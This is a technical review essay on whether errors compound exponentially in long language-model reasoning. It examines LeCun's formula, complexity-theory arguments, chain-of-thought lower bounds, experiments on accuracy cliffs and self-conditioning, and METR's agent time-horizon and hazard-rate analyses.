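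The theorem assumes that every step blurs the difference between the states that lead to "yes" and those that lead to "no", multiplying it by at most some factor η < 1. After L steps, the advantage is at most ρ₀ηᴸ, where ρ₀ is its initial value. It therefore falls below a chosen threshold τ once the chain is longer than

L* = ln(τ/ρ₀) / ln(η)

When ρ₀ = 1, this is the horizon formula with η in place of the step accuracy and τ in place of the required success rate. For η = 0.99 and τ = 0.5, L* is 69 steps. However, accuracy falls less than in LeCun's formula. At an advantage of 0.5, the best guess is still right 75 percent of the time, and on very long chains its accuracy falls to 50 percent instead of zero.

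Liao lists four conditions for this "process collapse": the state can hold only a limited amount of information, every step adds some randomness, the reasoning follows a single path without backtracking or resets, and no outside signal removes the accumulated uncertainty. These conditions make the blurring plausible, but the exponential decay comes from the assumption about η, which Liao does not derive from how a transformer works.

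The assumption looks wrong for a chain of thought that fits in the context window. The prompt stays in the text, and if the state includes that text, the prompt determines the answer as well after 10,000 tokens as at the start. In that case η is 1 and the theorem predicts no decay. The model may become worse at using the prompt, but ρ doesn't reflect that because it measures only the best possible guess.

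Liao also ran GPT-4o and a small Gemma model in TextWorld, a text-based navigation game. Agents that periodically reset their progress explored more and went back and forth less. The resets came with a rule that removed repeated moves, so it is unclear which helped, and the experiment did not measure ρ. Liao's conclusion is narrower than LeCun's because it allows long reasoning if the system divides it into segments shorter than L* and consolidates its results between them.

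### What the three assumptions exclude

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and says it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they are permanent. Later experiments test all three assumptions.

A constant error rate means that the 900th swap is exactly as risky as the first. This assumption excludes tasks with easy and difficult steps, models that get worse as the text grows, and models that improve with practice. Eventual failure is still certain if the hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error at the next step given success so far, never falls below some fixed positive level, even if errors are not independent. If the hazard rate keeps falling, eventual failure may not be certain. For example, with a rate of 1/(t + 1)² at step t, the risk is 25 percent at the first step and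 11 percent at the second, but the overall success rate stays above 50 percent however long the task is.

Assuming that errors are independent rules out a common cause, such as a misread instruction that spoils many steps at once. Consider 100 runs of 100 steps each, with 100 errors among the 10,000 steps. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs are error-free. If one run contains all the errors, 99 runs are error-free, and if every run contains exactly one error, no runs are. The average error rate is 1 percent per step in all three cases, so it cannot by itself predict how often long tasks succeed.

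The assumption that errors are permanent excludes a model that detects a wrong cup order and goes back, or a verifier that rejects a bad step and has it redone. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, much like the second proposition in *Faith and Fate*, in which a system can leave the right track and return to it with some probability at each step. Miranda argues that if the two-state model fits the measured success rates better, LeCun's formula is still correct as algebra but does not describe the systems people run.

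## Whether tasks that need much computation must defeat language-model agents

Even a model that never made a random error would fail at a task that required more computation than it performed. In *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use this point to argue that language models and the agents built on them cannot do or check tasks above a fairly modest level of complexity.

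### The cost of a single pass

Attention compares every token with every other, and each comparison multiplies two lists of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. A pass over N tokens therefore takes about N²·d operations. Work on individual tokens adds about N·d², which Sikka and Sikka drop because they expect N to be much larger than d, now that some context windows hold a million tokens. The total does not depend on the prompt's content. Their copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it was a question about renewable energy or a puzzle about squares.

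They conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task whose complexity exceeds N²·d. In Theorem 1, they claim that a model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of N tokens containing a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N.

One of their examples is listing all nᵏ strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. Another is multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. A third is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by trying every route means comparing it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others.

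### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The entire proof of Theorem 1 is an appeal to the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In its usual form, the theorem is that if t₁(n) log t₁(n) grows more slowly than t₂(n), some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about t₂(n) steps but not in any fixed multiple of t₁(n) steps. For example, some problem can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

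The proof is a diagonal argument with a clock. The input is the text of a program M, which is n symbols long. To find the correct answer, a computer simulates M running on its own text and stops the simulation after n³ steps. If M has answered "yes" by then, the correct answer is "no". Otherwise it is "yes". Now suppose that some program always gave the correct answer in only about n² steps. Simulating a program slows it down by no more than a logarithmic factor, so when the input is this program's own text, the simulation finishes in time. The correct answer is then the opposite of the program's answer, which is a contradiction. (If the text is too short for n³ to exceed the cost of the simulation, adding meaningless comments makes it long enough.)

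A single pass of a language model is also a computation with a time limit, so there are problems it cannot solve. But the problem used in the proof is about the behaviour of programs, and the theorem does not establish how much time is needed to multiply matrices or plan a route. Showing that a task needs a certain amount of time requires a proof that no faster method exists. The running time of a naive algorithm is only an upper bound on the time the task needs.

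A task often needs much less computation than the obvious method uses. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.81 operations, and later methods have lowered the exponent below 2.4. To find the shortest route through n cities, a 1962 method by Held and Karp builds up the best partial routes in about n²·2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is 420 million steps, while comparing every route takes 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. Counting the possible strings of length k from n symbols takes only a few multiplications, because the answer is nᵏ, though Sikka and Sikka treat it as a variant of listing them all.

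### Comparing the operations

The figures for Llama don't support the theorem either. Cubing the length of a 17-token prompt gives 4,913, but the model performed about 22 million times as many operations. That is 6.4 billion operations per token, or about two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights. On a short prompt, then, nearly all the computation is work on individual tokens, which the formula N²·d leaves out. At this rate, N³ does not exceed the number of operations in a pass until the prompt reaches about 80,000 tokens, and including the operations for attention would raise that threshold.

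One problem with Theorem 1 is that it compares a task of size n with a prompt of length N, and n can be far smaller than N. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* quotes another wording, in which the task needs N³ operations and d is smaller than N. The task then needs more than N²·d operations, but this wording no longer covers the matrix example. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so the prompt must contain at least that many tokens. For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications.

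More importantly, the model runs a pass for every token it writes. The product of two 100 × 100 matrices has 10,000 entries, so writing it out takes at least 10,000 passes. Software can store earlier results to reduce the computation in later passes, but each new token still has to go through all the weights. At 6.4 billion operations per token, the model would perform 6.4 × 10¹³ operations while writing the answer. A longer output thus gives the model more computation, which Theorem 1 does not account for.

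A model may fail at a task even when a single pass performs more operations than the task needs, because the pass cannot use them to run whatever algorithm the task requires. For example, following a list of n cup swaps takes only n steps, but a single pass probably cannot do it for long lists because the network's depth is fixed.

### Reasoning models and their token budgets

Sikka and Sikka intuitively doubt that reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer, escape the limit, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same bounded amount of computation, and a single step of the task may need more. This would matter if the step could not be divided into smaller ones. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, however, each token records one step of a Turing machine, so any algorithm can be divided into steps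 small enough for a single forward pass.

Their other reason is that reasoning budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. They cite experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution grows exponentially with the number of discs. They are right about tasks with enormous outputs. Listing every 20-token string that can be made from two distinct tokens would take about 21 million tokens, far more than fit in a window of 256,000. But the size of the budget depends on the product, and a limited budget does not make every cubic task impossible.

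They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This undermines their view of reasoning models, because if one copy of a model writes some steps and a second copy continues from them, the result is the same as if the first copy had continued by itself.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives a sound version of the argument. Suppose every algorithm for a task needs at least t(n) steps and a pass takes about n² steps. The model must then write at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because otherwise running the model would be a faster algorithm. Each pass takes more computation as the chain grows, and Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound accounts for this by showing that a Turing machine can reproduce r written tokens in roughly r² + n² steps. A task that requires n³ steps therefore takes at least about n^1.5 tokens,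 and n³ tokens are enough. For n = 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the model needs somewhere between 1,000 and a million tokens.

It is difficult to find a task to which this applies. Tomlinson and colleagues describe proven lower bounds on the running time of specific problems, beyond the trivial n, as "virtually nonexistent". Many practical claims therefore depend on a conjecture. One is that P is not equal to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. If that is true, no chain of polynomial length can always find the shortest route.

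### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

Sikka and Sikka also conclude from the amount of computation in a pass that one agent cannot in general check another's work on a task that needs much computation. Proving that no shorter route exists through a set of cities does seem to be hard in the worst case. But they arrive at 10¹⁷ candidate routes for 20 cities by assuming that the checker may not use bounds or shortcuts. If a planning program has proved that every route must be at least 1,000 kilometres long, a route of exactly 1,000 kilometres is the shortest, and confirming its length takes 20 additions. Specialised programs have used such bounds to prove that routes through tens of thousands of cities are optimal.

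A delivery firm may also accept any route under 1,100 kilometres, and then checking a route only requires adding up its distances. Many other tasks are like this. Finding a timetable without clashes or the prime factors of a large number can take a long search, but a program can check the finished timetable line by line or multiply the factors together.

Checking a solution can take less computation than finding it, even when finding it is not especially hard. According to Sikka and Sikka, verifying the solution to a cubic task would in general take at least cubic time, but their own example, matrix multiplication, is an exception. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 tests whether A × B = C by picking a random list x of zeros and ones, multiplying B by x and A by the result, and comparing this with C multiplied by x. For n × n matrices, that takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is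 wrong, each test detects it with probability at least one half, so 20 independent tests miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

Some checks do need a lot of computation. Sikka and Sikka give the example of software, which language models now write in large amounts. A program with 30 on/off variables can be in more than a billion states, and examining them all soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Every checker faces this problem, though, whether or not it uses a language model. If the program's author supplies a formal proof with the code, the check can take much less computation, but someone has to find the proof.

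### More written steps solve more problems

The intuition behind *Hallucination Stations* does have a rigorous counterpart for chains of thought. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any ε > 0 and any suitably regular function r(n) that is at least n,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems solvable in about r(n) written steps, and the symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains every problem in the class on the left and at least one more. For example, if r(n) = n and ε = 0.01, some problem can be solved in about n^1.01 written steps but not in any fixed multiple of n steps.

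Adapting the proof of the time hierarchy theorem would require a transformer that can simulate any other from its description, and Le and colleagues see no clean way to define one. They instead use the known simulations between transformers and Turing machines. A Turing machine can reproduce r written steps of a transformer in at most r³ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, Turing machines can solve some problems in r⁹ steps that they cannot solve in r³, and a transformer can carry out those r⁹ machine steps in about r⁹ written steps. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with about r⁹ written steps than with r.

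Padding the input narrows this gap. Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers could solve in n written steps every problem they can solve in n². Take any problem that a transformer solves in n³ steps, and add m^1.5 asterisks to each input of m symbols. The padded input has a length N of about m^1.5, so m³ is about N². A transformer that ignores the asterisks therefore solves the padded problem in about N² steps. By the supposition, some transformer S solves it in about N steps.

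To solve the original problem, a new transformer receives the m symbols without padding, writes the asterisks itself as the first part of its chain of thought, and then continues as S would. This takes about m^1.5 steps, which is less than m². Everything solvable in n³ steps would therefore be solvable in n², and hence in n. Repeating the argument with larger exponents gives the same result for n⁵ and then for n⁹, which contradicts the gap already established. Much of the technical work goes into making attention skip the asterisks and copying the result at the last real symbol to the end of the padding, where the chain of thought begins.

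The theorem uses much the same idealised transformer as Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions. It doesn't settle what happens when r(n) is smaller than n, or whether a logarithmic factor of extra steps would be enough to solve more problems. Like the time hierarchy theorem, it doesn't identify a useful task that needs the extra steps. It does show that if a product lets reasoning tokens grow only in proportion to the length of the prompt, the model can't solve some problems that it could solve under a slightly more generous limit.

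### How long a chain particular problems need

Bounds exist for particular problems, but they depend heavily on how the theorist models attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends Hahn's method to chains of thought. The proof fixes a small share of the input, as Hahn's did, and then a bounded number of further input symbols for each token in the chain. Together, these fixed symbols determine the entire chain and the answer. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, most of the input is still free when the answer is determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer, so the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input.

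The same kind of bound holds for finding the median of N numbers and for computing the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. A chain that decides whether one point in a network can reach another needs a length of at least order E log V, where E is the number of links and V the number of points. Amiri and colleagues also construct chains that come within a logarithmic factor of these bounds. For multiplication, they replace the schoolbook method, which takes N² steps, with a method based on the Fourier transform, which takes about N log N. For 1,000-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, this reduces a million steps to about 10,000.

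Small transformers trained to compute the parity of up to 500 bits succeeded when they wrote down the running parity after every bit, or after every second or third bit, but not when the gaps were much longer.

These are worst-case bounds for hard attention, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to use much shorter chains. Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention network computes parity without a chain, although networks do not learn that solution in training.

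Tomlinson and colleagues use a different model of attention, in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the rest while the model produces one token. Parity is easy in this model, but majority needs a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input, even though a single averaging head can compute it in other models. The same linear bound holds for connections in a network and for a matching task, which asks whether the last number and any two earlier ones sum to a multiple of a given number.

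GPT-5.2 was tested on all three tasks, with 500 examples at each of six sizes, up to a size parameter of 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell quickly to the level of guessing. With reasoning, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75 percent.

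In another test, they switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in a set number of words. For matching and network connections, 50 or 100 words gave only part of the improvement, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at the largest size. This fits the theory, which implies that any fixed limit becomes too small for these tasks as the input grows. But a chain that grows in proportion to the input is practical for inputs of ordinary size. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such a chain is also enough for everything an ordinary algorithm computes in linear time. Some tasks need less. If each entry in a list of n items points to another entry, following k pointers takes only k tokens.

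### Leaving the computation to ordinary code

An agent that can run code does not have to write out a long computation. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices stored in files, the model can write a few lines of Python, and an ordinary processor then performs the billion multiplications. The same code works for matrices ten times as wide, so the number of tokens hardly depends on how much computation the task needs. The model still has to write the right program and report its result correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not always do this, even with long sums.

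Web Directions points out that Sikka and Sikka's proof concerns an unaided model, so agents of this kind fall outside its assumptions. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as a way to mitigate the limits. Vishal Sikka went further in a WIRED interview, which Landymore quotes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, saying that a "pure LLM" has the limitation but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". That claim is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, which explicitly includes agents.

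The time hierarchy theorem still limits an agent with a code tool, just as it limits any other computer user. Held and Karp's method finds the shortest route through 20 cities within seconds on a laptop. For 60 cities, it needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which is far too many for the laptop whether a person or a language model starts the program.

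## Whether errors are constant, independent and permanent

LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and permanent. Testing the first two assumptions requires a task that can be made longer without making its steps harder, because otherwise a falling success rate might only mean that longer tasks contain more difficult steps. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built such tasks from simple repeated operations and found that errors became more frequent as the tasks got longer. Data on agents doing programming work seem at first to show the opposite.

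### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model carries out a plan, separately from how well it makes one. Their prompt supplies both the plan and the necessary knowledge, so any errors come from execution. It contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter English words. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is 31 and "chair" is −12, the correct reports are 31 and then 19.

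The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All except the smallest model of each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, less than half the time completed 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would do so 86 percent of the time.

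To test whether the error rate changed during a run, the team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore did not count against later turns, but accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

Accuracy could fall because the text grows longer or because it contains the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that length contributes. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training a model to predict the most likely continuation, since a record full of wrong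 totals makes another wrong total more likely.

Larger models avoided only the first effect. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may work out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history helped non-thinking models too, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Self-conditioning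 also appeared in three tests for agents: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), GAIA (research questions) and WebShop (online shopping).

In another test, the team looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could handle no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is easier than it looks, because a model can add up parts of the list separately. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

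### Errors that build up in attention

Independence can also fail within a single answer. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list, adding decimal or binary numbers, and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually 200 for each model at each length, with reasoning switched on. Independent errors with a constant rate would produce LeCun's curve, but they report that it fits the data poorly. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.)

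They trace the errors to attention. Each step of an addition requires only two digits and a carry, but the attention heads also give some weight to irrelevant tokens. This slightly distorts the vector from which the network chooses its next token. The network still chooses the correct token if the distortion stays below a threshold, but writes a wrong one if it crosses it. Writing a correct token removes the distortion, because the token records only the digit and not the vector that produced it. The same weights process every step, so a flaw in how they handle one token can affect the whole answer.

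An answer is completely correct if even its largest distortion stays below the threshold τ. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this largest distortion has q components, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly beat the right one. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σcᵅ, where c is the length of the task. The accuracy is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

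Here r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise. The function γ(s, x) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The value of α is 1/2 if the small errors from different tokens are independent, because they partly cancel, and 1 if they all push in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli use α = 1.

With q = 2 and α = 1, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

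For r = 0.0001 and a length of 50, rc² is 0.25, so the accuracy is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98 percent. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating attention errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays high for longer than under a constant error rate and then drops more sharply, but on very long tasks it declines more slowly. On those tasks, accuracy is close to 1/(rc²), so doubling the length divides it by four. For other values of q and α, it falls in proportion to c^(−αq). The main text of the paper mistakenly gives the exponent as −2αq, which would mean dividing by 16 in this example. The expansion in the paper's appendix agrees with −αq.

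With two adjustable numbers for each model and task, the formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit once the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. They also tried having Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first turning each one into a polynomial, which labelled every digit with its place. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt, as one would expect if attention was confusing similar digits.

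The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Setting α to 1/2 fitted the data about as well as setting it to 1, and Raju and Netrapalli preferred 1 because they could interpret the resulting values of q. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a constant, independent error rate than for any particular alternative.

### The accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a similar drop on three other tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two integers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators while keeping track of one overall factor. Pauli operators are symbols from quantum physics that combine position by position according to a small table. GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models worked without tools, though not every model did every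 task. Most tests used 100 problems at each length.

Hou and colleagues compared 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was almost perfect on short problems and then collapsed at what they call an accuracy cliff. The length at which half of the answers were correct ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The data ruled out independent errors with a constant rate in all 19 combinations. This is most surprising for letter replacement, because each letter can be replaced without looking at the others, so a wrong letter does not make the next one harder.

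They describe the cliff with the formula

P(correct) = exp(−bN·gᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of steps, b is the error rate on a problem of one step, and g is the factor by which each added step raises the error rate. When g is 1, this is the familiar exponential decay. The fitted values of g were between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a small excess over 1 has a large effect. With b = 0.001 and g = 1.02, accuracy is 88 percent at 50 steps, 49 percent at 100 and 0.003 percent at 200. With g = 1, it would still be 82 percent at 200.

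Hou and colleagues also tried three other curves with a cliff. These fitted the data about as well as this formula, and one of them fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations. The choice of curve made little difference to the cliff's location.

Both this study and Raju and Netrapalli's compare whole answers of different lengths. They show that the average step is more likely to be wrong in a long answer than in a short one, but not that the 150th step is more likely to be wrong than the tenth. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so longer problems meant much longer replies. Sinha and colleagues measured errors turn by turn, and their results are the direct evidence that errors become more frequent during a run.

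Dividing a task into parts can move the cliff to longer problems. It would gain nothing if the error rate were constant, because the model would still have to get the same number of steps right. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide the Pauli problems into two parts, the cliff moved from about 80 positions to 136, and with three parts it moved to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it often made mistakes when it divided a problem or put the results back together.

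### Tokens that matter more than others

All of these tasks require every step to be right. In ordinary prose, many words follow almost automatically from the words before them, and a slip in one of them may not affect the argument. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore give up the single error rate in LeCun's formula. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others:

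P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They suggest that e_non, the error rate of the ordinary tokens, approaches zero as the context grows, and that k grows more slowly than n. Suppose that e_key is 1 percent, the other tokens are always right, and k is the square root of n. A text of 10,000 tokens then has 100 key tokens and is correct 37 percent of the time. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, the success rate falls as a power of n. If k stops growing at 50 because the important decisions have all been made, the success rate stays at 61 percent however long the text gets.

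The hopeful conclusion depends on k growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. But if the share is 9 percent at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. In a list of cup swaps, every recorded order is a key token, so k also grows in proportion to the length of the list. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth as a hypothesis and their model as a synthesis of other people's results. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

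### Time horizons for agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected data on how AI agents' success at realistic tasks depends on task length. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They define a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

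In the original paper, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and 80 percent horizons were about one fifth as long as 50 percent horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

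The method has other weaknesses, many of which METR points out. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Agents do worse on messier tasks. The people who supply the human times are skilled but new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone already doing the job. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its estimates.

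A horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also wants tasks that people could not easily divide among themselves, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its longer tasks are therefore quite unlike the repetitive ones on which accuracy collapsed, and they tend to be harder than its shorter ones.

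### From a half-life to a falling hazard rate

METR's S-shaped curve summarises the results without explaining them. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler model with a constant hazard rate. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

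where H is the 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, as in LeCun's formula. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks. The model implies that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He thought the good fit suggested that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

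Ord noticed that the human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard rate they would complete about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks. They actually completed more than 20 percent.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a second parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)ᵏ)

The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, rises with length if k is greater than 1, and falls if k is less than 1. (This k is not the number of key tokens.) Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

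In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it. He put the typical value of k for agents at about 0.6.

The value of k makes little difference near the 50 percent horizon and a great deal far away from it. For a 50 percent horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

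| k | Success on a four-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 31% | 0.04 seconds |

A falling hazard rate therefore makes success on long tasks more likely, but shortens the tasks that can be done with 99 percent reliability. But the last entry is absurd as a claim about skilled professionals, which shows the risk of extending the curve so far beyond the data. Hamilton found that METR's S-shaped curve fitted about as well as the Weibull curve. Each fitted better for seven models, and METR's was slightly better overall. According to Ord, the 99 percent horizon is 20 times longer on METR's curve, and there is not enough data to tell which curve is right. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short,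 and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Estimates for individual models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50 percent horizon but only an average 80 percent horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. But Hamilton's fit gave it about the same k as other models, and Ord could not explain the discrepancy.

### How errors can rise while the hazard rate falls

Hamilton takes the falling hazard rate as a sign that models "get better over time", but Sinha and colleagues saw them get worse. Both measurements can be correct because METR's tasks differ in difficulty.

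Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and its risk of failing rises from hour to hour on both kinds:

| Risk of failing among the runs still on track | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Hard tasks | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| All tasks together | 40.5% | 16% | 6.6% |

In the first hour, the agent fails on 1 easy task and 80 hard ones, or 81 of its 200 runs. Only 20 of the 119 remaining runs are on hard tasks, and 17 of those fail in the second hour, along with 2 easy ones. By the third hour, nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The overall risk falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the agent becomes less reliable on both kinds of task.

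METR does not record when a run goes wrong, so Hamilton and Ord infer the hazard rate by comparing success on short and long tasks, as though a long task were a short one continued. If each length includes both easy and hard tasks, the average success rate falls quickly at first and then levels off as tasks get longer. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture could make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it was constant for every task. The same applies to people of different abilities, whose results METR combines into one human curve. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may therefore reflect differences among people rather than a human talent for correcting mistakes.

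There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at about two and a quarter hours at the time. If every task had been a fair coin toss and GPT-5 had made six attempts at each, which is METR's current practice, it would have had the same result every time on only about 3 percent of tasks. Most of the failures near the horizon are thus correlated errors, which recur when the agent tries again. An average success rate of 50 percent is therefore little guide to how much chance affects the result on any one task.

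Averaging over problems with different but constant error rates cannot explain the accuracy cliff, because it always gives a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential, and the curves of Hou and colleagues fall faster. The error rate on those repetitive tasks therefore depends on length.

### Models that can recover

A falling hazard rate could also mean that agents notice their mistakes and correct them, in which case errors would not be permanent. Miranda's two-state model describes such recovery. If e is the chance of leaving the right track at each step and u is the chance of returning to it, the probability of being on track after n steps is

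u/(e + u) + (e/(e + u))·(1 − e − u)ⁿ

This is LeCun's formula when u = 0. If e and u are both 1 percent, the probability of success is 57 percent after 100 steps and 50 percent after 1,000, compared with 37 percent and 0.004 percent under LeCun's formula. The probability levels off because, in the long run, the system returns to the track as often as it leaves it.

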